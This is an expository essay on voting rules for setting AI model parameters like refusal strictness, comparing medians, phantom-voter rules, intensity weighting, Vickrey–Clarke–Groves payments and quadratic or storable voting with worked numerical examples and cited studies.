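| Angle between the groups' arrows | Disputes the minority wins |
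| --- | --- |
| 30° | 40% |
| 90° | 37% |
| 150° | 26% |
| 170° | 11% |

Strategic reporting makes this worse. The majority can always choose a report that brings the average back to its own true direction, whatever the minority reports. If the arrows are at right angles, for example, the majority can report an arrow about 42° from its real preference, on the side away from the minority's arrow. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium where each group settles on one report. Such an equilibrium doesn't always exist. With a 40% minority, none exists if the arrows are more than about 138° apart, because one group can always gain by changing its report.

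Averaging works better for minorities on a bounded scale, because the majority can't report a value past the end of it. An arrow has no such limit, so the majority can always overshoot.

Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie in this model, but it also lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone is honest. More than half of the reports on each feature come from the majority, so every median is the majority's weight. Feffer and colleagues suggest this might be worse than averaging. They also point to earlier work by El-Mhamdi and colleagues on the geometric median, the set of weights with the smallest total distance to all the reported sets, which is not strategyproof in general.

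Phantoms could give the minority some influence, but only if they are spread over the right range. Suppose a 60% majority gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, and the minority does the reverse. With phantoms evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the medians are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the averages. If weights can be negative and the phantoms are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, the medians are 0.2 and 0, and the majority wins every dispute again.

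The all-or-nothing result for the median depends on there being two uniform groups. In a real population, people who disagree about one feature may agree about another, and the median could match different people's preferences on each. Feffer and colleagues also consider following one randomly chosen person. This gives people an incentive to be honest and lets a 40% minority win 40% of disputes on average, but they cite the objection that it leaves too much to chance.

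### Voting on each question separately

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider rules that settle each question to a model by a separate vote between two answers, rather than having the model follow a single set of weights chosen by vote. An extra vote for an answer must never make the model less likely to give it. They prove that nobody gains by lying under these rules if each person's total benefit is the sum of their benefits from the individual questions. They describe these rules as an analogue of generalized medians, which also work as a series of yes-or-no votes.

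Refusal strictness shows the connection. Suppose everyone agrees on how to order borderline questions from the riskiest to the safest, and the voter at 10 wants the model to refuse the riskiest 10%, the voter at 20 the riskiest 20%, and so on. A majority vote on each question refuses the riskiest 30%, which is the plain median. Alternatively, the model could refuse each question with a probability equal to the share of voters who want it refused:

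| Questions, starting with the riskiest | Voters who want a refusal | Chance of refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 10% | 5 | 100% |
| Next 10% | 4 | 80% |
| Next 10% | 3 | 60% |
| Next 40% | 2 | 40% |
| Next 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Last 10% | 0 | 0% |

The model then refuses 44% of questions overall, which is the average of the five peaks, yet no voter has a reason to exaggerate. If the voter at 70 reported 100, the model would refuse more often only on questions that this voter wants answered. Moulin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the rule chooses a chance of refusal for each question instead of a single cut-off. As a result, the model refuses many questions on some occasions and answers them on others. The clinic that wanted predictable refusals on its advice line would dislike this rule.

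This second rule is equivalent to following a randomly chosen voter on each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match the rule's average effect on everyone's welfare, or come arbitrarily close to it, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. The designer can give some people a higher chance of being chosen, but must fix those chances before anyone reports, as with phantoms.

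A vote on one number can go badly wrong when people disagree about which questions are dangerous. Suppose there are ten questions and five voters, and each question worries a different pair of voters. Every voter then wants to refuse four of the ten questions, so all five peaks are 40 and any efficient rule gives 40. But for any given question, three of the five voters want it answered, so a majority vote on each question refuses none of them. A developer that sets strictness to 40 therefore refuses four questions that a majority wants answered, and it selects those four using its own risk ranking. Before holding a vote on strictness, the developer should check that people roughly agree on that ranking.

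Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse the common practice of pooling all labels without regard to who gave them. If the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, pooling has the same average effect as following a random labeller on each question. Pooling is also strategyproof if labellers always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference.

The apparent contradiction with Kleine Buening and colleagues comes from the two papers' different assumptions. Labellers can gain by exaggerating when their consistency reveals how much they care and the method adds up the estimated weights. If a label records only which answer is better, they cannot exaggerate how much they care. The equivalence also requires the model to keep giving answers with the probabilities it learned, so the guarantee no longer applies if a developer makes it always give the more probable answer.

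Following a random labeller can lose almost all the possible value when a few people care far more than a majority on the other side. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using people's past choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and self-driving car accidents. The random-labeller rule lost only a limited fraction of the best total value. However, some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers would have been better off with a model that chose at random.

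The main comparison didn't include a majority vote on each question, which is the closest equivalent of a plain median. Because the researchers reused old choices, the data also can't show how people would behave if they knew the rule. The guarantees depend on how good the features are, and the features may leave out things people care about.

### Exchange rates between harms

Some moral disagreements come down to one number. A developer could ask how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. If five voters say 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, the median is 30 and the average is 44. If the developer instead asked how many harmful answers are as bad as one needless refusal, the same voters would say 1/10, 1/20, 1/30, 1/70 and 1/90. The median is 1/30, which is the same exchange rate as before, but the average is about 1/24, not 1/44.

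Conitzer, Brill and Freeman described the general problem of crowdsourcing such trade-offs in 2015. Feffer and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Conitzer and others, along with work by Zhang and colleagues, with proposing strategyproof methods based on medians.

With three or more harms, the medians can contradict each other. Suppose three voters compare harmful answers, privacy leaks and needless refusals:

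| Voter | Leaks per harmful answer | Refusals per leak | Refusals per harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Median | 2 | 10 | 40 |

The medians can be inconsistent with each other even though each voter is consistent. If a harmful answer is as bad as two leaks, and a leak is as bad as ten refusals, a harmful answer should be as bad as 20 refusals, but the median is 40. The developer could hold votes on only two of the rates and calculate the third, but the result depends on which rate the developer leaves out.

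Freeman and colleagues noted in 2019 that trade-off rules could also divide a budget by converting each person's proposal into ratios between the amounts. At the time, nobody had analysed how people might manipulate such a vote.

### Tournesol's median and its hidden phantoms

Tournesol is a website where users compare YouTube videos and say which ones they would recommend more widely. An early paper about the site, *Tournesol* (2021), stressed the importance of strategyproof learning. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) describes the software that has calculated the site's scores since September 2023. The software turns each user's comparisons into scores, puts different users' scores on a common scale, and combines them.

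A plain median is risky here because many videos have only a few ratings. If just one person has rated a video, that person decides its score. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, developed a *regularised median* to limit this. It picks the score *z* that minimises

*z*²/(2*L*) + the total distance from *z* to the ballots.

The second part alone would give the plain median. The first part, the regularising term, pulls the score towards 0, which represents a neutral video. The number *L* is the most that one voter can change the score by taking part.

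The regularising term acts as a whole set of phantoms. Suppose *k* of *n* ballots are above the result and the rest are below. Raising *z* slightly brings it closer to *k* ballots and further from *n* − *k*, while the first part grows at a rate of *z*/*L*. At the minimum these effects balance, so

*z* = *L*(2*k* − *n*).

As *k* goes from 0 to *n*, this gives *n* + 1 fixed values, evenly spaced from −*nL* to *nL*. These are the phantoms in Moulin's theorem, so the rule is a generalized median, and nobody can gain by misreporting a single score that they submit directly.

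These phantoms behave differently from those of the linear median, because they stay the same distance apart as more people vote. Suppose a developer used this rule for refusal strictness, with 50 as the neutral value and *L* equal to 5 points:

| Voters | Phantoms | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One, at 90 | 45, 55 | 55 |
| The usual five | 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 | 45 |
| 1,000 at each of the five peaks | every 10 points, on and beyond the scale | 30 |

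A small group can hardly move the setting from its default, while a large one gets the plain median. This seems sensible for a setting that few people vote on. The rule also limits the damage from fake accounts, because ten of them can move the result by at most 50 points, and a smaller *L* would reduce that further. But the rule isn't consistent. If two groups each have the usual five ballots, each gets 45, but merging them gives 40.

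Allouah and colleagues tested their full system in simulations with 150 voters and 300 items. A plain median of the raw scores failed to recover the true scores because voters used the scale in different ways. Regularisation made the system slightly less accurate when everyone was honest, but more accurate when some voters were malicious. They leave open whether the full system is strategyproof. Its users submit comparisons instead of scores, and the software adjusts each user's scale using other people's ratings, so a lie about one video could affect other videos' scores.

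The live site departs further from a plain median. Hoang and colleagues explain that users have more voting power if they have a trusted email address or other users vouch for them, and that private ratings count half as much as public ones. The rule is therefore not anonymous. It also aims for the 20% point of the ballots instead of the middle, so a video needs broad support to get a high score.

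None of these studies reports that a developer has set a parameter of a deployed AI system by a median vote. Tournesol is the closest of these cases to a median vote in use, but it scores videos and doesn't set how an AI developer's model behaves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists places where machine learning already combines preferences, including auctions, ranking systems and training on human comparisons, but doesn't list a median vote. The public consultations by OpenAI and Anthropic didn't use a median vote to fix a setting either. A company could have held such a vote without publishing it.

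## What is lost when strength of preference is ignored?

A person's *intensity* is how much they lose for each point the result moves away from their peak. The plain median gives the smallest total loss only if everyone has the same intensity. Suppose the voters at 10, 20 and 30 each have an intensity of 1, while the voters at 70 and 90 each have an intensity of 4.

| Result | Loss of the voters at 10, 20 and 30 | Loss of the voters at 70 and 90 | Total |
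| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 | 400 | 430 |
| 40 | 60 | 320 | 380 |
| 50 | 90 | 240 | 330 |
| 70 | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| 90 | 210 | 80 | 290 |

A setting of 70 gives the smallest total loss. It is the *weighted median*, the middle ballot when those at 10, 20 and 30 count once each and those at 70 and 90 count four times each. Choosing the plain median, 30, nearly doubles the loss.

If the voters at 70 and 90 both become more and more intense, the total loss at a setting of 30 approaches five times the loss at 70 but never exceeds it, because 70 is still 20 points too low for the voter at 90. If only the voter at 90 becomes more intense, the ratio of the loss at 30 to the loss at 90 grows without limit. At an intensity of 100, the total loss is 6,190 at 30 and 290 at 90, a ratio of about 21. At an intensity of 1,000, the ratio is about 208.

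Researchers call this kind of gap *distortion*. According to a survey, *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), Procaccia and Rosenschein defined it in 2006 as the worst-case loss from knowing only part of what people prefer. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) gives an example with 100 voters and two options. Half the voters gain 1 each if the first option wins, and the other half gain 100 each if the second wins. The ballots are evenly split, so a rule may well pick the first option, which is worth 50 in total instead of 5,000.

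Flanigan and colleagues conclude that any rule that picks a winner from rankings, without using chance, can do arbitrarily badly. Other researchers have proved finite limits on how badly such rules can do, but only by restricting how much people's stakes can differ. Some assume, for instance, that each person's benefits from all the options add up to the same total. Flanigan and colleagues doubt that real elections satisfy such assumptions, because a decision can affect a minority much more than the majority that outvotes it.

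### Why no placement of phantoms solves this

A designer could require four votes to loosen the setting, which gives 70 for these ballots. But suppose the intensities were reversed, so that the voters at 10, 20 and 30 lost 4 per point and the other two lost 1. The rule would still give 70, because the ballots and the phantoms would be the same.

| Result | Total loss if the strict voters are more intense | Total loss if the permissive voters are more intense |
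| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 500 | 200 |
| 30 | 430 | 220 |
| 50 | 330 | 420 |
| 70 | 230 | 620 |

Between 20 and 70, any move that lowers one total raises the other. With more extreme intensities, no compromise is tolerable. Suppose one voter loses 100 per point and everyone else loses 1. The intense voter could be the one at 10 or the one at 90, and the result must be the same in both cases. Any result is at least 40 points from one of them, and that voter loses at least 4,000 if they are the intense one. At that voter's peak, the whole group would have lost at most 230. In one of the two cases, then, the total loss is at least 17 times the minimum.

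This argument applies to every rule that uses only peaks, whether or not it is strategyproof. More detailed ballots wouldn't help a strategyproof rule under which any value can win, because such a rule can use only peaks.

A designer can still use what is known about intensity before the vote. Gershkov and colleagues point out that the goal used to choose the phantoms may depend on intensities even though the rule ignores them. If past evidence shows that people who want strict refusals usually have more at stake, it is reasonable to require four votes to loosen them, though this requirement suits the typical vote and can be wrong for a particular one.

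### Intense minorities can want more refusals or fewer

A parent whose teenager has attempted an overdose may have a lot to lose from a model that readily answers questions about drug doses. Someone giving a dying relative morphine at home may have as much to lose from a model that refuses to check a dose in the middle of the night.

So far, the intense minority has been strict. Reversing the scale gives an intense minority that is permissive. The peaks are then 10, 30, 70, 80 and 90, and the voters at 10 and 30 lose 4 per point. The table shows the total loss, with the result in brackets:

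| Rule | Strict minority is intense | Permissive minority is intense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain median | 430 (30) | 430 (70) |
| Linear median | 380 (40) | 380 (60) |
| Four votes to loosen | 230 (70) | 500 (80) |
| Lowest possible | 230 (70) | 230 (30) |

Compared with the plain median, requiring four votes to loosen lowers the total loss by 200 if the intense minority is strict and raises it by 70 if that minority is permissive. The linear median lowers the loss by 50 in both cases, because it gives a minority on either side some influence. Both rules do worse than the plain median if the majority has the more intense preferences. If the peaks stay the same but the intensities are reversed, the total loss is 220 under the plain median, 320 under the linear median and 620 if loosening takes four votes.

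Ignoring differences in intensity does no harm if they balance out. If the voters at 10 and 90 lose 4 per point and the other three lose 1, the weighted median is 30, the same as the plain median. The developer therefore needs to know whether the people with intense preferences are mostly on one side, which can't be learned by counting peaks.

### When too lax is worse than too strict

People can also care more about errors in one direction. Single-peaked preferences, as Jennings and colleagues define them, can be lopsided to any degree. Suppose the voter at 30 loses 5 for each point that the model is too permissive and 1 for each point that it is too strict. They would lose 50 at a result of 20 and 40 at a result of 70, so they would rather the model be 40 points too strict than 10 points too permissive. Someone with the opposite attitude would lose 10 at 20 and 200 at 70, but both vote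 for 30.

The best setting for the five voters was 70 when laxity was three times as harmful as strictness. If the same five ballots came from voters who lose 1 for each point of laxity and 3 for each point of strictness, the best setting would be 20, where the total loss is 160, compared with 190 at 30.

A question like "How strongly do you feel about this?" wouldn't detect lopsidedness, because the answer is a single number, while a lopsided person needs one number for how much they mind a model that is too lax and another for one that is too strict. In the original example, the voter at 70 loses 160 at the plain median because they lose 4 for every point by which the model is too lax. That loss doesn't depend on how much they would mind a model that is too strict.

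People's ballots do reflect some of the lopsidedness in their losses if they are unsure how the model will behave. Suppose the developer aims for the winning value, but the model's actual strictness is equally likely to land anywhere within 10 points of it. Someone whose ideal strictness is 30, and who loses three times as much from laxity as from strictness, should then vote for 35. This lowers the chance that the model is too permissive for them from a half to a quarter. But the 5-point margin only guards against the developer's imprecision, and doesn't show how badly that person would be hurt if the group chose 20.

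### Dahl's problem

Political theorists have debated the same difficulty since at least the 1950s. Kendall and Carey's *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968) illustrates it with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four people hardly care what they do, but Mr. Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Many people would say he should get his way.

Kendall and Carey quote Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) on the political version of this problem. Dahl thought someone could accept majority rule when both sides care equally, yet find it intolerable when a bare majority with a slight preference defeats a minority nearly as large with a very strong one. Kendall and Carey complain that he gives no ethical reason for the exception and appeals to political stability instead. They also care about keeping a society's members willing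 to cooperate, but they deny that a preference should win just because it is intense.

The stability argument applies unevenly to AI settings. Users who find a model too strict can switch to a competitor, which gives the developer a reason to listen to them. People endangered by what others do with a permissive model can't protect themselves by leaving, so they may have less bargaining power even if they have more at stake.

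Constitutional safeguards don't reliably help either. According to reading notes on Dahl's book at adambrown.info, he thought that neither judicial review nor equal representation of the states in the US Senate solves the problem. Requiring four votes to loosen a model has a similar weakness, because it protects any two strict voters, even if they barely care.

Kendall and Carey also quote Henry Mayo, who replied in 1960 that a passionate minority would rarely face a lukewarm majority unless the minority was permanent or alienated. The loss remains even if minorities change from one vote to the next. Suppose the five voters again trade places across five settings, and whoever has the peak at 70 or 90 loses 4 per point. Taking turns makes the plain median fair to everyone, but each voter loses 430 over the five votes, compared with only 230 if loosening takes four votes.

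### Can anyone compare different people's losses?

The totals of 430 and 230 treat one point lost by the voter at 70 as equal to four points lost by the voter at 10. If nobody can make such comparisons, the totals mean nothing. Three voters would still prefer 30 to 70 and two would prefer 70 to 30, which favours the median. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) cite Jonathan Riley's argument that simple majority rule is the best approximation to maximising total welfare when comparisons between people are impossible.

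That objection also rules out one of the main arguments for the median, that it minimises total loss. This claim requires comparing people's losses too, since it assumes that each point of distance from a person's preferred value is an equal loss for everyone. The only argument left is that no other value would beat the median in a majority vote.

A rough comparison may also be enough. Moving the setting from 30 to 70 increases the three permissive voters' combined loss by 120 and reduces the two strict voters' combined loss by 80 times their intensity. The move reduces the total loss if that intensity is above 1.5, so the developer doesn't need to know whether it is 3, 4 or 5. The threshold is much higher for a small minority. If 99% of people lose 1 per point and the other 1% want a stricter model, each member of the minority must lose more than 99 per point before tightening reduces the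 total loss.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by the effect on how well a person's life goes, and say strong feelings alone don't earn extra power. A developer can check stakes of this kind more easily, by looking for evidence of injuries or missed treatment. Kendall and Carey doubt that polls asking people whether they agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure intensity in a politically useful way. Under either view, a voter at 90 who is merely disgusted by permissive models wouldn't count four times as much as anyone else.

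### Do equal votes show equal respect?

Perhaps people should have equal votes even when their stakes differ, because an extra vote marks someone as a superior. The philosopher Niko Kolodny writes that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say." *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes him but argues that weights based on stakes needn't create a hierarchy.

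Brighouse and Fleurbaey go further, arguing that equal votes can be disrespectful. They think power should be proportional to what a person has at stake. On this view, equal votes are right for general elections, where stakes are roughly equal, but not for decisions that matter enormously to a few people and very little to the rest. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a similar view with an example of three people and three proposals. Each proposal is vital to a different person, and the other two are mildly against it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, so everyone loses the vote that matters most to them.

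In the refusal example, proportional weights would give the voters at 70 and 90 four votes each, and the median would be 70. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, voters have no more reason to lie than under simple majority rule. The same is true of a weighted median.

It is hard to decide who should get the extra votes. A company that has built a profitable product on a permissive model could claim a very large stake. Angell and Huseby respond to a similar worry, that weighted votes would favour the rich, by arguing that the amount of money at stake doesn't determine how important an interest is, and that a small group's way of life can outweigh a billionaire's investment. That seems right in principle, but the developer would have to judge the stakes of real customers, who would have an incentive to overstate them.

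Equal standing is also compatible with rules other than the plain median. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, points out that following one randomly drawn ballot gives everyone an equal chance of influence without giving the majority control. Under that rule, the expected total loss for the five voters would be 408, only slightly less than 430. Every anonymous phantom-voter rule also counts ballots equally, including the one with a total loss of 70. Respect for equality may rule out extra votes for people with more at stake, but it doesn't determine where to place the phantoms.

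### What happens if ballots ask about intensity?

The strongest practical defence of ignoring intensity is that people would exaggerate it. Suppose each voter reports a peak and an intensity from 1 to 10, and the developer takes the median weighted by intensity. The result is 70 if everyone is honest, but if everyone claims 10, the weights are equal and the result is 30, the same as the unweighted median.

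Weighting votes by reported intensity can also increase the total loss. If the three permissive voters claim 10 while the strict voters honestly report 4, the weighted median falls to 20 and the total loss is 500, compared with 430 under the plain median. The honest voters bear most of that loss. Ignoring intensity at least guarantees that nobody can use a false claim to take influence from honest voters.

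This is a good reason not to let people choose their own weights, but for these five voters, the loss under the plain median is still 200 greater than under the best setting. The developer can still use evidence from outside the vote to place the phantoms in advance.

Intensity can also affect the result by changing who votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a 40% minority with high stakes that wins because enough of the less affected majority stays at home. If the whole minority votes, this happens once more than a third of the majority abstains. In the refusal example, if the voters at 10 and 20 abstain, the remaining ballots are 30, 70 and 90, and the median rises from 30 to 70. But turnout is an unreliable measure of stakes, because some of the people with the most to lose may be children or too ill to vote.

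Voters may also take other people's losses into account. In Flanigan and colleagues' model, each voter gives some weight to their own benefit and the rest to the group's average benefit. If every voter has some of this *public spirit*, several common voting rules no longer have unlimited distortion.

In the refusal example, the voter at 30 could change the outcome alone. Each one-point increase in the setting between 30 and 70 raises this voter's own loss by 1 and lowers the group's average loss by 1. If they give the average more weight than their own loss, they most prefer 70. Voting for 70 makes it the median and reduces the total loss from 430 to 230.

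The voter at 30 can do this only if they know how much the others stand to lose. Flanigan and colleagues suggest organised discussion before a vote, and cite evidence that it can make people more public-spirited. A developer could publish accounts from people harmed by permissive answers and from people harmed by refusals, although whoever selects the accounts could influence the result.

### Rights and limits instead of votes

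Some claims of severe harm may not belong in a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see human rights as an application of their principle, because many rights protect matters in which only one person has a real stake, such as what they think or whether others may beat them. The freedom to act can reasonably end where it is likely to harm others. On this view, someone endangered by a pathogen shouldn't have to outvote people who want the model to help make it.

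A floor is the crudest way to protect a minority with strong preferences. A floor of 70 raises the plain median to 70 and lowers the total loss from 430 to 230. But if the permissive voters are the ones with strong preferences, the same floor raises the total loss from 220 to 620. A floor also applies to every request on the scale, including harmless ones.

Removing particular requests from the vote is more precise. Suppose the voters at 70 and 90 lose 4 per point almost entirely because the model might tell someone how to take a lethal dose. If the developer always refuses such requests, these two voters might lose only 1 per point on the questions that remain. The plain median of 30 then gives the smallest possible total loss, 130, even if nobody's peak changes. The same approach can protect people who need permissive answers. A developer could guarantee that the model always explains what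 to do after an accidental overdose, however strict the public wants it to be.

This works only when the severe harm comes from requests that the developer can identify. A carer who loses a little time to each of hundreds of mistaken refusals may be harmed just as much in total, but there is no single question that a right could protect, so the carer is still outvoted if most voters want a strict model.

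## Can strength of preference be counted without rewarding exaggeration?

A weighted median fails when voters report their own weights from 1 to 10, because everyone can claim 10, which makes the result the same as the plain median. Even one voter who exaggerates can change the result. With honest weights of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, the result is 70. If the voter at 30 claims a weight of 10 instead of 1, voters at or below 30 hold 12 of the 20 total, which is more than half, so the result drops to 30.

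Claiming a larger weight never gives a voter a worse result, because each extra unit of weight works like an extra ballot at the voter's own peak. If the result is above that peak, the extra ballot can pull it down but not past the peak, and the same holds in the other direction. Claiming the maximum weight of 10 is therefore a best choice whatever the other voters do.

The theorem that strategyproof rules can use only voters' peaks applies to a single vote without payments. A developer can get around it by charging for influence, linking several votes, or accepting that people will be only roughly honest. It can also get the weights from something other than voters' own reports of intensity.

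### Weights that voters can't choose

The weighted median stays strategyproof if the weights are fixed before the vote, because it is then one of Moulin's non-anonymous rules. These rules assign each group of voters a fixed value, which here is 100 for any group with more than half the total weight and 0 for every other group. The voters at 70 and 90 together hold 8 of the 11 units of weight, so they can keep the result at 70 or higher.

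Phantom-voter rules can also use weights. Jennings and colleagues extend their worst-case argument for the linear median to voters with different weights. In the example, a strictness of 70 needs support from 70% of the weight and has 73%, so the weighted linear median is also 70.

The difficulty is deciding what the weights should measure. Exposure to harm might justify the weights of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, but a company might prefer to weight people by how much they use the model. If the voters at 10, 20 and 30 send five, four and three requests a day and the other two send one each, weighting by use puts the weighted median at 20, a change of 50 points in the setting.

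Use is easy to measure, but a voter who knows that requests earn weight can easily send more of them, so the developer would have to count only requests sent before it announced the vote. Exposure to harm is harder to fake, but someone has to estimate it, probably for broad groups such as parents or nurses. Those estimates will miss large differences within each group.

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such weights concentrate power in whoever sets them. They add that developers already have this power when they train on pooled labels, because the choice of labellers determines whose preferences count. They leave open who should set the weights.

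The paper also analyses a rule that maximises people's total benefit while keeping each person above a minimum. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In the paper's data on chatbot answers, a stricter minimum lowered the average benefit, mainly because protecting a few people greatly reduced the benefit to others. But the extra weight depends on the preferences people report, and the paper doesn't claim the rule is strategyproof.

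### Paying for influence

Economists have a standard way to make people report intensity honestly, which is to charge them for the effect they have on others. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* works as follows for one setting:

1. Each voter reports a peak and how many dollars they lose for each point of distance from it.
2. The developer picks the setting with the smallest total reported loss.
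3. Each voter pays the amount by which their participation increased everyone else's total loss.

With losses of $1, $1, $1, $4 and $4 per point, the developer picks 70.

| Voter's peak | Best setting without this voter | Others' loss at that setting | Others' loss at 70 | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 70 | $170 | $170 | $0 |
| 20 | 70 | $180 | $180 | $0 |
| 30 | 70 | $190 | $190 | $0 |
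| 70 | 90 | $210 | $230 | $20 |
| 90 | 70 | $150 | $150 | $0 |

Only the voter at 70 pays. Without that voter, the setting would be 90. Lowering it to 70 means an $80 loss for the voter at 90 and saves the three permissive voters $60 in total, so the voter at 70 pays the $20 difference. That voter is still better off, because a setting of 90 would have cost them $80.

Exaggerating no longer helps. If the voter at 30 claimed to lose $10 per point, the setting would drop to 30, which would save that voter $40. But the others' loss would rise from $190 to $430, and the voter would have to pay the $240 difference.

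This works because a voter's own loss plus their payment equals the group's total loss minus an amount the voter can't affect. Each voter therefore wants the group's total loss to be as small as possible, and an honest report leads the developer to choose the value that minimizes it.

If the number of voters is odd and everyone reports the same loss per point, the mechanism charges nobody and chooses the plain median. Removing any one voter leaves two middle peaks, and the original median is at or between them, so it is still a best setting for the others.

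Its main drawback is that it measures intensity in money. Jennings and colleagues note that it requires *quasi-linear* preferences, meaning that a person's benefit is the value they put on the result minus what they pay. Adding up dollars then treats a dollar as equally important to everyone. Suppose the voters at 70 and 90 are poor, and a dollar matters four times as much to them as to the others. They would offer only $1 per point to avoid the same harm, and the setting would be 30.

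The developer also can't return the money to the voters. Suppose it shared the $20 equally, so each voter got $4 back. If the voter at 90 claimed to lose $6 per point instead of $4, the setting would still be 70, but the voter at 70 would pay $60. Everyone's refund would rise to $12, so the voter at 90 would gain $8 by lying. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) points out that an outsider therefore has to take the surplus, which is often impractical.

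According to *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013), Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that only payments from the Groves family make honesty everyone's best choice while always minimising the total loss.

Payments also lack the median's protection against coordinated groups. Suppose the voters at 10 and 20 both report a peak of 20 and a loss of $20 per point. The setting drops from 70 to 20. Neither pays anything, because if either hadn't voted, the other's report would still have produced 20. One person with two accounts could do the same.

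### Buying votes at rising prices

*Quadratic voting* replaces these payments with a price list. In a yes-or-no vote, a person can buy any number of votes, and the total cost is the square of that number. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and four cost 16. *Voting Squared* (2015) proposes this for politics, arguing that older protections for minorities, such as supermajorities and weighted votes, cause gridlock or corruption.

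Each extra vote costs more than the last: 1 credit for the first, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and 7 for the fourth. A person keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them. A vote is worth what they have at stake multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the result. Someone with four times as much at stake therefore buys about four times as many votes. If every vote cost the same, anyone who found the first one worth buying would have no reason to stop.

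Suppose the five voters must choose between 30 and 70. The permissive voters each lose 40 if the result is 70 instead of 30, and the strict voters each gain 160. If they buy votes in proportion to these stakes, 70 wins by eight to three. The developer could also start at 30 and hold a separate vote on each 10-point increase. The strict side would win every vote up to 70. On the increase to 80, the voter at 90 would buy four votes in favor, but the voter at 70 would buy four against and the permissive voters would buy three between them, so strictness would stay at 70.

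*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a proof by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl that only quadratic pricing works in this way for every distribution of stakes. The proof assumes that voters treat their chance of deciding the result as fixed. This is plausible in a large electorate, where one person's purchases barely change the odds.

In a small group, voters can gain by understating how much they care. If the voter at 90 expects the voter at 70 to buy four votes against the other side's three, the voter at 90 can buy none and save their credits. If the voter at 70 reasons the same way, 30 wins by three votes to zero. Even in a large group, people have to guess how close the vote will be, and those who think it will be close buy more votes than equally affected people who don't.

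Rising prices also make fake accounts attractive. Sixteen votes cost 256 credits from one account but only 16 credits from sixteen accounts. *Toward Web 4.0* reports this weakness and cites numerical examples in which a form of quadratic voting is less resistant to bribery than ordinary linear voting. It also describes work on voters who want the same outcome but differ in how much they know about it, where the rising price can push the better-informed voters to abstain. A developer should therefore be wary of using quadratic voting to estimate a fact, such as how often people misuse the model's answers.

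If the credits are real money, rich people can buy more influence. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) analyses a version that removes this advantage by giving everyone the same number of credits to spend across several issues. There must be more than one issue because if people had 100 credits for a single issue and couldn't use them elsewhere, everyone would buy ten votes and the result would be an ordinary majority decision.

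### One budget for many settings

A developer with dozens of settings can make people pay for influence on one setting by giving up influence on another. Suppose the five voters also vote on filter strength and have the same peaks there, but with the intensities reversed. Each voter gets 5 points of weight to divide between two weighted medians. If they divide the points honestly, the results are:

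| Setting | Weights | Result | Total loss | Total loss under the plain median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 | 70 | 230 | 430 |
| Filter strength | 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 20 | 200 | 220 |

Nobody can claim a weight of 4 on both settings, because that would take 8 points. The total loss over both votes falls from 650 to 430, but the voter at 30, who would have got their favourite value twice under the plain median, now loses 80.

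As long as people judge the settings separately, they still have no reason to misreport their peaks, but they may misreport their intensities. The voter at 70 could move weight to the filter, putting 1.5 points on strictness and 3.5 on filter strength. Strictness would stay at 70, because the voter at 90 also supports it, but filter strength would rise from 20 to 30. A fixed budget stops people from exaggerating on every setting at once, but they can still move points away from votes they expect to win or lose anyway.

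The economist Alessandra Casella developed a similar idea, *storable votes*, for committees that decide a series of yes-or-no proposals. Each member has one regular vote per proposal and a stock of bonus votes to spend whenever they like. In *An experimental study of storable votes* (2006), Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested this with students at two Californian universities. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in turn. A computer assigned each student a stake in each proposal, and students earned money when the decision went their way.

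Compared with one vote per proposal, storable votes increased the group's gains over random decisions by 38% in pairs and 4% in groups of six, but reduced them by 3% in groups of three. Pairs benefited most because a disagreement between two people with one vote each ends in a coin toss. In a group of three, ordinary majority voting already works well, and someone who hardly cares about the last proposal can use leftover votes to overrule the other two.

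The students rarely followed the theoretically best strategy, which is hard to calculate. But most cast more votes when they had more at stake, and the groups earned about as much as the theory predicted. This is encouraging for public votes, where few people would work out a strategy.

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) ran a less artificial test by asking 647 Californians about four proposals prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Participants divided 100 points among the proposals according to how much each one mattered to them. About half then got a bonus vote to use on one proposal. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, casting either four ordinary votes or fewer, stronger ones. If they cast only one vote, it counted twice as much as an ordinary vote.

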